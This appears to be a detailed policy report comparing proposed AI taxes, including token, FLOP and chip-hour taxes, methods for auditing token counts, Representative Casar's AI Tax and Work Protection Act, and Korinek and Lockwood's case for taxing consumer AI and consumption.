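They also make the problem harder than their tax requires. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the government can compare the provider's tax return with its invoices and bank deposits, as it does for any sales tax. A provider that hides tokens still has the customers' money in its account. Token audits matter much more for a fixed charge per token like Cuban's, especially on subscriptions and free services, where customers don't pay by the token and nobody outside the company has a reason to count them.

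### What researchers have tested

Nobody has tried the whole sequence. Researchers have tested several ways to verify token counts, mostly to protect customers from overcharging.

A provider can overcharge by splitting words into more tokens than the model did, for example by reporting "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced it as one. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) designed a test for this in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*. An auditor sends the provider a series of prompts, uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens each answer should have taken, and adds up the evidence of overreporting. In trials on simulated providers running small open-weight models, the test caught the dishonest ones within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one.

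The auditor needs access to the model to run the test, so it would help more with inspections than with outside checks. It also checks for overreported counts, while a tax cheat would underreport them. An auditor could probably reverse the test, but the experiments didn't cover that.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *IMMACULATE* that customers cannot detect a false token count from the answers alone. They propose random spot checks. The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, which reveals nothing about the model but makes it hard to substitute another one later. An auditor then poses as an ordinary customer and, after getting an answer, asks the provider for a mathematical proof that the answer came from that model.

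A small number of checks can catch a provider that cheats, even one that serves billions of requests a day. If the provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and a check has only a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest answer, about 3,000 checks would catch it with 95% probability. In the prototype, the checks reduced the servers' output by less than 1%. But Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't tell the auditor from other customers, and an auditor who poses as a customer can't see how the company uses its model internally.

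The newest prototype, from November 2026, uses signed receipts. AI agents often send requests through an intermediary that chooses which provider will answer. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the companies on both sides of each handoff sign a receipt for it, and an auditor matches every request the provider accepted to exactly one receipt. Either side can produce its copy if the other leaves a request off the bill. The system added 54 to 66 milliseconds to a request and rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries in one set of tests.

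These receipts would help a tax authority because they count reused stored tokens separately from newly processed ones, and hidden reasoning separately from the visible answer. Congress could then choose which kinds of token to tax. But a company that sends requests to its own model would hold both copies of every receipt. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) notes that a locked record of tokens helps a later audit but doesn't prove that the provider ran the model faithfully.

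### Taxing the operations themselves

The alternative, a FLOP tax, would charge for the arithmetic a model performs. A FLOP is a single operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, explains how to estimate the number of operations from a model's size.

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. The parameters it uses to process a given token are called active, and in many large models these are only some of the total. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

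The table compares a tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) operations with a token tax at Cuban's maximum rate of 50 cents per million tokens.

| Activity | Operations | FLOP tax | Token tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 100 billion active parameters produces a million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 20 cents | 50 cents |
| A model with 20 billion active parameters produces a million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 cents | 50 cents |
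| A company trains the larger model on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | $6 million | None |

The estimates leave out the operations a model uses to relate each token to the ones before it, which increase as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training text was mostly of moderate length, Erben and colleagues found that a detailed calculation gave a total only about 6% higher than the simple formula. The estimates in the table also exclude the prompts the models read, failed training runs and any later training that refines a model's behavior. They assume that both models split text into tokens in the same way.

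### Training or use

The taxes differ most in the last row of the table. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens or on access to a model misses most of the work of developing it. Congress could tax training tokens too, but nobody sells them, so there is no invoice to check.

For a popular model, most of a FLOP tax would fall on use, not training. Training takes three times as many operations per token as use, so the tax on use overtakes the tax on training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 30 trillion in the example. A model with a tenth of the late-2025 market of about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month would process that many in six days.

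Whether the tax falls on training or use affects what it can achieve. A training tax might suit a government worried about the development of dangerous models. But like a tax on buying servers, it doesn't raise the cost of using AI for one more task, so it would have little effect on whether an employer chooses AI or a worker, except by discouraging companies from building models at all.

Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as high for a FLOP tax and low for a token tax. Most of that difference seems to come from taxing training rather than from the unit of measurement. A FLOP tax that applied only to use would leave training untaxed, as a token tax does.

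### The case for tokens, for FLOPs and for both

Their main argument for tokens is that they follow the value of AI's work more steadily than operations do. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its maker then finds a way to do this with half the operations. The website replaces as much human work as before, but the tax owed falls by half if it is charged per operation and stays the same if it is charged per token.

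This is a reasonable argument for a fixed charge per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the bill. If competition forced the provider to pass on its savings, both the price and their tax would fall. Token counts aren't very steady either. A newer model that reasons at length before writing the same website might use 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

They also prefer tokens because a government could set different rates for different models and uses, which a raw count of operations (FLOPs) doesn't distinguish. They accept that FLOPs may be easier to audit and that some laws already refer to them. *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, is less optimistic about auditing FLOPs. It notes that providers already track and bill tokens, whereas a FLOP tax would require governments to monitor computing spread across many countries.

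Irwin and colleagues would welcome a mix of the two measures but don't design one. One option is to tax training by the operation and use by the token. Another is to tax tokens and check the reported number against operations. If a provider's chips could have produced 20 times as many tokens as it reported, an auditor should ask what else the chips were doing. The check would be rough, because idle chips could also explain the gap.

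### Chip-hours

A government that doesn't know a model's size can estimate operations from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. That share is typically between 20% and 60% in training, according to Erben and colleagues.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of top speed it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so at the example's rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations the tax would be $1.44, almost half the rent on a chip that costs $3 an hour. A rate of about 6 cents would cost the same as a 3% tax on the rent, and the tax on a million tokens from the larger model would then be just over a cent.

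The share of top speed at which chips run is the hardest of these figures to verify, and a tax on chip-hours could leave it out. At a flat $1.44 per chip-hour, a company would pay $2 per 10¹⁸ operations if it ran its chips at 20% of top speed, $1 at 40%, and about 67 cents at 60%.

The law would still have to adjust for faster chips, or companies could cut their tax by buying them. Manufacturers publish top speeds, but a chip can have several, depending on the number format. A chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. When the records don't show which format a company used, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the faster speed. That is sensible for a safety rule, where an overestimate does little harm, but it could double a company's tax.

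Faivre and Cen consider a percentage of the rental price more natural, since an hour on a better chip costs more. This tax would cover training as well as use. But a company that owns its servers pays no rent, so they would fall back on a fixed charge per unit for its internal use. Wyden's deemed minimum is another way to address this gap.

### What companies would do about it

The taxes would reward different economies. In this table, each company makes one change and keeps everything else the same.

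| Change | Token tax | FLOP tax | Chip-hour tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a model one-fifth the size | No change | Falls 80% | Falls by up to about 80% |
| Gives answers half as long | Falls by half | Falls by about half | Falls by about half |
| Uses a model one-fifth the size that needs five times as many tokens | Rises fivefold | No change | Little change |
| Does the same work in half the hours by keeping chips busier | No change | No change | Falls by half |

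A token tax therefore favors large models that use few tokens. Squire Patton Boggs similarly objects that a business's tax would depend on how wordy its model was rather than on the value of the work. A FLOP tax favors small models, and if it applied only to use, companies would have a reason to train small models for longer so they could replace larger ones. This would save electricity as well as tax. A government concerned about the power grid would thus do better to tax operations than tokens, though taxing the electricity itself would be more direct.

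Under all three taxes, a company could pay less by hiding its computing. Irwin and colleagues worry most about businesses that run open-weight models on their own servers, where no cloud company keeps a record. They suggest building monitoring into the hardware and creating an international registry of advanced chips.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that ordinary accounting could miss deliberate lies about operations, and proposes a device that would track every input that might have contributed to a result. Without this tracking, a company could do most of the work on unmonitored chips and bring in the results as if they were ordinary data. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for such complete monitoring was not available and would take a worldwide effort to introduce.

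### What governments can already see

The European Union already asks AI companies to count operations, for safety rather than tax purposes. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks and keep records of how it estimated the number of operations.

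These reports would be a poor basis for a tax because they cover only the training of the largest models, not their use. The larger model in the example took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would owe $6 million in tax without reaching the notification threshold.

The estimates are also too imprecise for a tax. The European Commission (2025) set out one method based on hardware and another based on the model's design. It allows a 30% margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. At the example's rate, a company at the threshold would owe $10 million, give or take $3 million. Erben and colleagues say that estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat a gap as evidence of a violation only if it exceeded a factor of about ten. Such errors are tolerable for a safety threshold because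 most models fall well above or below it, but under a tax every error changes what somebody owes.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that vague rules about what to count let companies game the thresholds. For instance, the rules may leave unclear whether a company that combines ten separately trained models into one must add up the operations for all ten. A tax could avoid this question by charging for every operation when it happens, whichever model it was used for. But it would also charge for safety tests unless Congress exempted them, and an exemption would give companies a reason to call other work safety testing.

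Cloud bills are more useful, because cloud companies already know which chips each customer rented and for how long. This information gives a safety regulator only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and a company could hide a large run by dividing it among several clouds. Neither problem would matter much for a chip-hour tax, because each cloud company would collect the tax on the hours it sold. The authorities would still have to find the hours that companies used on their own servers.

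### The cost of running the tax

Irwin and colleagues expect critics to call their system a "bureaucratic nightmare". They admit that the commission, the audits and the constant revision of standard rates would be expensive. They argue that the cost would be tiny compared with the revenue governments could lose to automation, but they don't estimate either amount.

Even if they are right, a government should compare the expense with that of a simpler tax that raises the same money. Standard rates for 50 models in 20 languages would require the government to maintain 1,000 averages, and companies replace their models often. A 10% sales tax on AI services would raise as much from paying customers as a 10% token tax, without requiring anyone to count tokens. Under either tax, the government would have to decide which services count as AI.

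Elaborate measurement is easier to justify for computing that has no price, such as free services and a company's internal use. Chip-hours look like the cheapest way to measure it. An auditor could compare a company's reported hours with its tax deductions for servers. If the company had deducted the cost of 100,000 chips but reported hours for only 60,000, the auditor could ask why.

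## The higher of token value and revenue: Representative Casar's bill

Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has proposed taxing AI use that has no price by estimating the value of its tokens. On August 6, 2026, he introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 10044, with Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. An AI company would calculate its tax twice, once on the value of its tokens and once on its revenue, and pay the larger amount. Both rates would rise with unemployment, and the tax would fund public jobs.

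### Who would pay

Companies that develop a foundation model or sell access to one would pay the tax, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many tasks. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill-tracking service's summary, also lists companies that modify such models. The bill covers only large models and excludes some research and nonprofit uses. The tax would start a year after enactment.

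Some models are sold through two such companies. Suppose a developer sells tokens to a cloud company for $100, and the cloud company resells them for $120. At 3% each, the developer owes $3 and the cloud company $3.60, so the total tax on a $120 purchase is $6.60. Unless the cloud company gets a credit for the developer's tax, developers will have a reason to sell directly. Irwin and colleagues avoid this double taxation by exempting sales to other businesses. Casar could not do the same without defeating his purpose, because the employers who might replace workers with AI are business customers.

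### The two calculations

The token calculation is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens a company processes, and the revenue calculation is 3% of what the company receives for AI services. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, notes that revenue also includes certain transactions with affiliated companies. The three companies in this table are invented.

| $ million a year | Sells all its tokens at market price | Runs a popular free chatbot | Uses its model only internally |
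|---|---|---|---|
| Value of tokens processed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Revenue from AI | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| 2% of token value | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3% of revenue | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Tax due | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The token calculation determines the tax once a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. The gap between the rates gives companies that sell most of their tokens some protection from overestimates of the tokens' value. The first company would still owe $30 million if the government valued its tokens 50% too high.

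Whether a subscription adds more to the revenue calculation or the token calculation would depend on how much the customer uses. A customer who pays $20 a month and uses $50 worth of tokens adds 60 cents to the revenue calculation and $1 to the token calculation. One who uses $10 worth adds 60 cents and 20 cents. The company compares its totals, so its light users can offset its heavy ones. Such mismatches may become rarer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June note for corporate lawyers, describes the major AI providers as moving from flat fees to charging by the token, which brings revenue closer to token value.

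Comparing totals creates the same gap as in Wyden's receipts tax. The first company could process another $500 million worth of tokens for its own use and still owe $30 million, because 2% of $1.5 billion equals 3% of $1 billion. If Congress instead charged 3% on sales and 2% on the value of unsold tokens, the company would owe $40 million.

The rule on affiliates is meant for companies that sell AI cheaply to a sister company. Suppose a developer charges its sister company $20 million for AI worth $200 million. The revenue calculation would yield $600,000 on the price charged but $6 million on the market value, so the rule works well only if it uses market values. Even then, the two companies could merge, which would leave no transaction to count. The token calculation would yield $4 million.

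How much free and internal use the tax covers depends on which tokens count. PRIA describes a tax on tokens "processed", while *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to the tokens that companies "sell". If only sold tokens counted, the internal user in the table would owe nothing and the free chatbot would probably owe $12 million. The bill's official title refers to "token usage", which fits PRIA's description better.

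### Why value works better than a count

In an interview with The New York Times's DealBook newsletter, reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar said he chose the larger of two measures to stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". The bill defines tokens only as discrete units of data, according to Leddy, so companies would have plenty of room to redefine them.

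A tax on value already removes most of the benefit of making tokens longer. If a company makes its tokens twice as long, it processes half as many and can charge twice as much for each, so their total value stays the same. The revenue calculation is more useful against a company that undervalues its tokens. A company that sold $1 billion of AI and valued its tokens at $100 million would still owe $30 million, based on its revenue. Free and internal use bring in no revenue, so the calculation sets no minimum tax on them.

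Taxing tokens by value also avoids the worst problems of Mark Cuban's flat charge, because Casar's tax per token would fall with the price and could never exceed it. The tax on text in Mandarin would be higher than on the same text in English only if the provider charged more for the Mandarin.

### Pricing tokens that nobody buys

Tax law usually defines fair market value as the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on, when both know the relevant facts and neither has to trade. Tokens a company uses internally aren't sold, so their price has to be estimated. The Treasury would write the rules with the Commerce and Labor Departments, and it could choose among several methods. A hypothetical company, for example, processes 100 trillion tokens a year for its own use.

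| Method | Price per million tokens | Value ($ million) | Tax at 2% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's list price | $10.00 | 1,000 | 20.0 |
| The price its largest customers pay | $6.00 | 600 | 12.0 |
| The price of a rival model of similar quality | $3.00 | 300 | 6.0 |
| The cost of the computing plus 20% | $1.80 | 180 | 3.6 |

The highest tax is more than five times the lowest. The price large customers pay is probably the fairest choice, because a company that uses this many tokens would get a discount if it bought them elsewhere. That price is also fairly easy to check against invoices. The list price would overstate the value, and using a rival's price would lead to disputes over which models are similar.

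If a company keeps a model only for its own researchers, the Treasury can't use any of the company's prices to value the model's tokens. It would have to estimate a price from costs, as Wyden's staff would for data centers, and decide whether those costs include training the model. Tokens from a free chatbot are easier to value if the company sells the same model to businesses, because the Treasury could use that price.

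### Rates that follow unemployment

The 2% and 3% rates apply while U-4, a measure of unemployment from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is 5% or less. The official unemployment rate counts people who have looked for work in the past four weeks. U-4 adds discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them:

U-4 = (unemployed + discouraged workers) ÷ (labor force + discouraged workers)

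Muresianu's Tax Foundation article *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* gives an official unemployment rate of 4.4%. That is about 7.5 million people in a labor force of 170 million. U-4, which also counts discouraged workers, would be about 4.7% with 450,000 of them. If another 600,000 people lost their jobs, U-4 would pass 5% and the tax rates would start to rise, so an ordinary slowdown could trigger the increase.

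When U-4 exceeds 5%, the bill's formulas raise both rates. Suppose, for illustration, that a formula added one percentage point to each rate for every point of U-4 above 5%. At a U-4 of 7%, the rates would be 4% and 5%. The free chatbot company's tax would double from $20 million to $40 million, while the tax on the company that sells all its tokens would rise by two-thirds, from $30 million to $50 million. The tax would be based on token value once tokens were worth more than 1.25 times revenue, rather than 1.5 times. A formula that multiplied both rates by the same number would not change that threshold.

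U-4 counts everyone who is out of work, whether or not AI was the cause. In April 2020, for example, pandemic closures pushed official unemployment above 14%. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might cover a pandemic but probably not a normal recession. Without a suspension or adjustment, AI companies would pay more when a housing crash or an oil shock raised unemployment.

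U-4 can also miss damage that AI causes. A translator who loses her job to AI and takes worse-paid work in a shop does not count as unemployed. The bill would give the Bureau $20 million a year from 2027 through 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours, but the tax rates would not depend on its findings.

The money would go to a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, named after the New Deal's Works Progress Administration. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care and housing construction. The jobs would be at least 30 hours a week, with health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money each year could go to training.

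The agency would favor permanent jobs, but the rise in the tax would be temporary. If the program succeeded, U-4 would fall and the tax rates would fall with it, but employers would still have to pay the people they had hired. The trust fund could save some money from years of high unemployment, though those are also the years when new jobs are most needed.

The starting rates are low for Casar's goal, stated in his May article for The American Prospect, of creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. Suppose an employer replaces a worker with $20,000 of AI services a year, and a public job costs $80,000 a year. At 3%, the tax on those services would be $600, so funding one job would take the tax on AI services that replace about 133 workers. At 10%, it would take the tax on services that replace 40. The tax would also raise money from AI use that replaces nobody, and the program would depend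 heavily on that money.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing when another company runs it. The bill would therefore tax a company that deploys the model to reduce its workforce costs. Cuban would exempt open-weight models.

Casar's rule addresses a large gap in the tax base, but the condition would be very hard to enforce. Consider a company with 200 call center workers that installs an open-weight model. If it dismisses 50 of them the next month and tells investors that AI made this possible, the case is easy. But it could instead let the 50 leave over two years without replacing them, or keep all 200 and handle twice as many calls. In that last case, the company has avoided hiring 200 more people, but its payroll has not fallen. An auditor would have to decide what the company would have spent on workers without the model, and the company knows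 much more about that than the auditor does.

Osmonbekov reports that Jacobs has co-introduced a separate bill that would require large employers to disclose AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Those disclosures could supply evidence for the tax, but the tax would give employers another reason to blame layoffs on weak demand rather than AI.

The tax may be too small to be worth disputing. The company in the discussion of Cuban's plan uses 2 trillion tokens a year at 30 cents per million. If it runs an open-weight model itself, its tokens are worth $600,000 and its tax at 2% is $12,000. The tokens would be fairly easy to value, since cloud companies sell access to many open-weight models, but a dispute about why the company cut its staff could cost both sides more than $12,000.

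A low rate also makes avoidance less attractive. Under Cuban's tax, this company could save $400,000 a year by moving from a commercial provider to its own servers, even though computing there would cost twice as much. Casar's tax would add only $18,000 to the provider's $600,000 bill, so the company would stay with the provider. The incentive to move would grow if unemployment pushed the rate up, but the rate would have to reach about 100% before this company moved.

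### From the May article to the bill

In May, Casar proposed counting both the tokens and the computing power used to train and run AI models, likewise to stop companies from gaming the token count. By August, he had replaced computing power with revenue.

This change made the tax much easier to audit but gave up most of the tax on training. Under the May plan, a company that spent a year training a model and sold nothing would have owed tax on the computing. Under the bill, it would probably owe little until people started using the model, unless the Treasury decided that training tokens count as processed and found a way to price them.

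Casar also dropped his plan to tax AI used by big corporations at a higher rate than AI used by individuals. Providers would have had to sort their customers, and a large employer could have avoided the higher rate by buying AI through a small reseller.

His model for an adjustable rate was the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephone service for low-income households through a fee on telephone providers. Regulators adjust that fee every quarter to raise the amount the program needs. The bill instead ties the rate to unemployment, which makes the tax more predictable for companies but doesn't guarantee enough money for the jobs program. A fee that had to meet the program's costs could rise very high if AI prices fell.

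### Other taxes on AI revenue

The 3% rate matches one that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025, when he said the federal government could take 3% of the revenue from the use of AI models and redistribute it. He acknowledged that this was against his economic interest and called it a "reasonable solution to the problem". Amodei's tax would be based on revenue alone, so it would collect $12 million from the free chatbot company in the table and nothing from the internal user.

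Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was drafting a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue in March 2026, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Progressive presumably means that larger companies would pay a higher rate. Non-deductible means that companies couldn't subtract the tax from their taxable income. A 3% tax, for example, would cost a profitable company the full 3% of revenue, rather than the roughly 2.4% it would cost if the company could deduct it from income taxed at 21%. Deductibility would make no difference at first to a company with no profits.

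Schatz would spend the money on retraining, income support and health coverage for displaced workers. He put his unemployment trigger in a second bill, which would start an automatic government response if the national unemployment rate stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. Waiting two quarters would avoid reacting to one bad month but would delay help. His trigger would not change the tax rate, so AI companies would not pay more in a recession they didn't cause.

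Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its use of AI tokens. On $1 billion of sales, that rate would raise $100 million, more than three times as much as Casar's starting rate. DuckDuckGo would be paying as a customer of the AI industry, and customers may also end up paying much of a tax on providers.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September that combines new taxes on AI and on digital advertising, both aimed at the largest technology companies. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the money would pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. An advertising tax could raise money from a chatbot that is free because it carries ads, but it is less clear whether Casar's revenue calculation would count advertisers' payments as revenue from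 AI services.

### The arguments over the bill

Casar prefers this tax to a higher corporate tax because AI companies may take over a lot of work before they report a profit. He also argues that corporate profits may be unrelated to AI, whereas revenue from an AI tax would grow as AI spread and workers lost their jobs.

That link is looser than he suggests. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, said that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, the tax "will raise little revenue". This would be true if AI failed commercially. But if companies bought a lot of AI to help their workers and laid off few of them, the government would still collect 3% of a large market, for a jobs program that few people needed.

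The sponsors also argue that employers pay payroll tax on a worker and nothing comparable on AI. Muresianu, who opposes AI excise taxes in general, denies that the tax code favors automation, but he relies on the rules for deducting wages and equipment, which have no bearing on the complaint about payroll tax. The bill would do little to close the gap, since the tax on $20,000 of AI services would be $600, compared with $7,650 in payroll taxes on a $50,000 salary.

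Casar accepts that the tax may slow AI adoption and sees this as partly an advantage, because workers would have more time to adapt. Muresianu compares the idea to a tax designed to slow the railroads in the 19th century, and blames slow adoption of software for some of Japan's stagnation since 1990. He would rather introduce a value-added tax, make it easier for firms to deduct training costs and change the unemployment insurance rules that discourage hiring. His comparison is weaker against a 3% tax, which a company could easily absorb if AI were saving it a large part of a salary, than against the higher rate that rising unemployment could bring.

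In May, Casar responded to the objection that the tax would help China by saying he did not want a race to the bottom in which workers in both countries lose. That is a reason to accept some loss of competitiveness, but it does not show how large the loss would be. An expert quoted by Bloomberg Government objected that any AI excise tax would be regressive because companies would pass it on to consumers. Casar insists that providers should pay, but requiring them to send the money to the government would not by itself stop them from passing on the cost.

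The American Federation of Teachers and the public employees' union AFSCME support the bill. So does Asad Ramzanali, who compiled the list of 34 AI taxes. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Fortune's questions about whether they support the bill. Ramzanali cites a June survey by the advocacy group Working Families Power in which 69% of working-class voters favored funding support for workers by taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. The tax described in the survey is closer to the open-weight rule than to the main tax, which AI companies would owe whether or not anyone lost a job.

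Casar's own party has not settled on a policy on AI and job loss. At the bill's launch he complained that "no one really knows" where Democrats stand, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna of California became the third cosponsor on August 20. The House referred the bill to its Education and Workforce Committee and its Ways and Means Committee, and has not voted on it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, Casar will have to reintroduce it.

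## Taxing only final consumers: Korinek and Lockwood's alternative

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, an economist at the University of Virginia, would exempt AI that employers buy to replace workers, which Casar's tax would cover. Under the framework they published with the Brookings Institution in January 2026, a person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot would owe tax, but a bank that spends $20 million on the same model would not. The framework would also leave chips and data centers untaxed for now.

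Korinek and Lockwood would not tax a bank's use of AI, even if it takes people's jobs, because the bank uses AI to produce something else. They would instead tax what the bank eventually sells to households. Their main recommendation is to shift from taxing wages to taxing consumption in general, and a tax on consumer AI services is a small part of that.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI takes over much of the work, but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems that run themselves also use a growing share of output, for example to build more data centers and power plants.

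The first stage reduces how much taxes on wages can raise. If people work about 5% less when taxes cut their take-home pay by 10%, then by the paper's formula, taxes on labor can raise at most half of national output while workers earn two-thirds of it. If the workers' share fell to 29%, the maximum would be about 25% of output, roughly what all American taxes raise today.

Consumption taxes would make up the difference, because people pay them whether their money comes from wages or from wealth. A 50% tax on spending has the same effect as taking a third of everyone's wages and a third of the wealth they already own. A steady rate doesn't penalize saving, since a dollar is taxed at the same rate whether its owner spends it this year or in ten years. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all current U.S. taxes.

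The table gives their verdict on five common proposals.

| Proposal | What it taxes | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Chips and data centers | Avoid, unless consumption taxes fall short | Tax the hardware of self-running AI systems |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Avoid, unless consumption taxes fall short | Tax the robots of self-running AI systems |
| Token tax | AI-generated text, images and video | Tax sales to consumers, exempt businesses | Cannot raise enough |
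| Robot services tax | Services such as robotic home cleaning | Tax sales to consumers, exempt businesses | Cannot raise enough |
| Digital services tax | Services such as AI assistants | Tax sales to consumers, exempt businesses | Cannot raise enough |

Whether Korinek and Lockwood would tax a purchase depends more on the buyer's purpose than on the product. They would tax a graphics chip bought to play games at home, because that is final consumption. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter article for Brookings, they compare a tax on AI's basic infrastructure to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no say in the analysis.

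Albrecht points out that a token tax that exempts businesses is just a sales tax on consumer AI services, and he would not call it a compute tax. He is right, and a sales tax would be much easier to run because nobody would have to count tokens.

Providers would still have to know which customers were businesses. A freelance designer might use one $20-a-month subscription both for client work and to plan a vacation. State sales taxes already deal with such cases through exemption certificates, and at 5% the tax would be only $1 a month, so few people would bother to cheat. Free chatbots are a bigger gap, which any tax on revenue would share.

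### When taxing compute would become right

An AI company could run itself and put all its income into more data centers. It would employ nobody, report little profit and sell little to households, so taxes on wages, profits and consumption would collect little or nothing from it. At that point Korinek and Lockwood would tax its capital directly, including its compute.

They compare the problem to harvesting a tree that is still growing. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. At 4%, if AI systems had $10 trillion left after their own spending in a year, the government would take $400 billion for human use and leave the rest to grow. The best rate is higher if people are less willing to put off consumption while AI makes them richer. In one example, where AI capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax,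 the best rate is 11%.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Matthew Weinzierl (2025) of Harvard Business School doubts that this stage calls for such a novel tax. If humans are still in charge, he expects them to tax capital much as they do now. He thinks governments already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits partly because this makes the economic system legitimate in the public's eyes. He also asks why the AI would let humans tax it if they were not in charge.

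His second question is hard to answer. The harvesting tax seems to require an AI system independent enough to spend money for its own purposes but obedient enough to pay the tax. The paper describes a more plausible way the same problem could arise, in which a few people own the AI industry, already consume all they want and reinvest the rest. Heavy investment alone would not cause this problem, because the hyperscalers' shareholders expect to spend the returns eventually, and a consumption tax can raise revenue then.

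### Why inputs should go untaxed

The exemption for businesses is based on a theorem from 1971. Diamond and Mirrlees proved in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* that a government that sets its other taxes well should not tax what businesses buy from one another, even if it cannot achieve the distribution of income it wants.

The proof requires several conditions. The government must be able to tax everything consumers buy or sell, including each kind of labor, at whatever rate it chooses. Businesses must take market prices as given. They must also earn no pure profit, meaning profit beyond the return that investors need, or the government must take all of it. Production must not harm consumers directly, as pollution does.

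Under these conditions, businesses have no spare profit to pay a tax on inputs, so they have to pass it on in the prices of finished products. The government could therefore raise the same money by taxing the finished products instead, without raising their prices any more than the input tax would. This would also avoid a kind of waste that only the input tax causes.

Suppose a business can make a product with either $100 of computing or $110 of other inputs. It chooses computing. A 20% tax on computing raises that cost to $120, so the business switches to the other inputs. This wastes $10 of resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would be the same whichever method the business chose, so the business would keep using computing.

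Even if the $110 is a worker's pay, the theorem implies that the business should use the computing and that the government should help the worker through other taxes, if necessary by subsidizing that kind of labor. A supporter of the tax may still welcome the switch from computing to the worker.

The same reasoning rules out tariffs on imported inputs, such as Trump's 25% tariff on chips, when a country buys too little to affect the world price. A large buyer can sometimes gain by forcing foreign sellers to cut their prices. The United States may buy enough AI chips to do this, unless the chip makers have plenty of other customers.

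### Cascading from computing to the final product

A tax on every sale also cascades. Suppose the rate is 5% and a cloud company sells computing for $100. A model company uses that computing to provide a service it sells for $200, and another business uses the service in a product it sells to consumers for $400. All prices exclude tax.

| Arrangement | Tax on computing | Tax on model service | Tax on final product | Total | Share of final price |
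|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, tax on every sale | $5 | $10 | $20 | $35 | 8.75% |
| Cloud and model companies merge, tax on every sale | $0 | $10 | $20 | $30 | 7.5% |
| One company owns the whole chain, tax on every sale | $0 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 5% |
| Three companies, tax on the last sale only | $0 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 5% |

If each seller added the tax it had paid to its own price, the total in the first row would rise to $36.01.

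Combining the three companies saves $15 in tax, whereas a tax on the last sale alone gives nobody a reason to merge.

A value-added tax gets the same result while collecting from every seller. The model company would charge $10 in tax, subtract the $5 in tax it had paid on computing and send the government $5. The final seller would charge $20, subtract $10 and send $10. With the cloud company's $5, the total is $20. The United States has no value-added tax. State sales taxes can exempt business buyers, but the exemptions are often incomplete.

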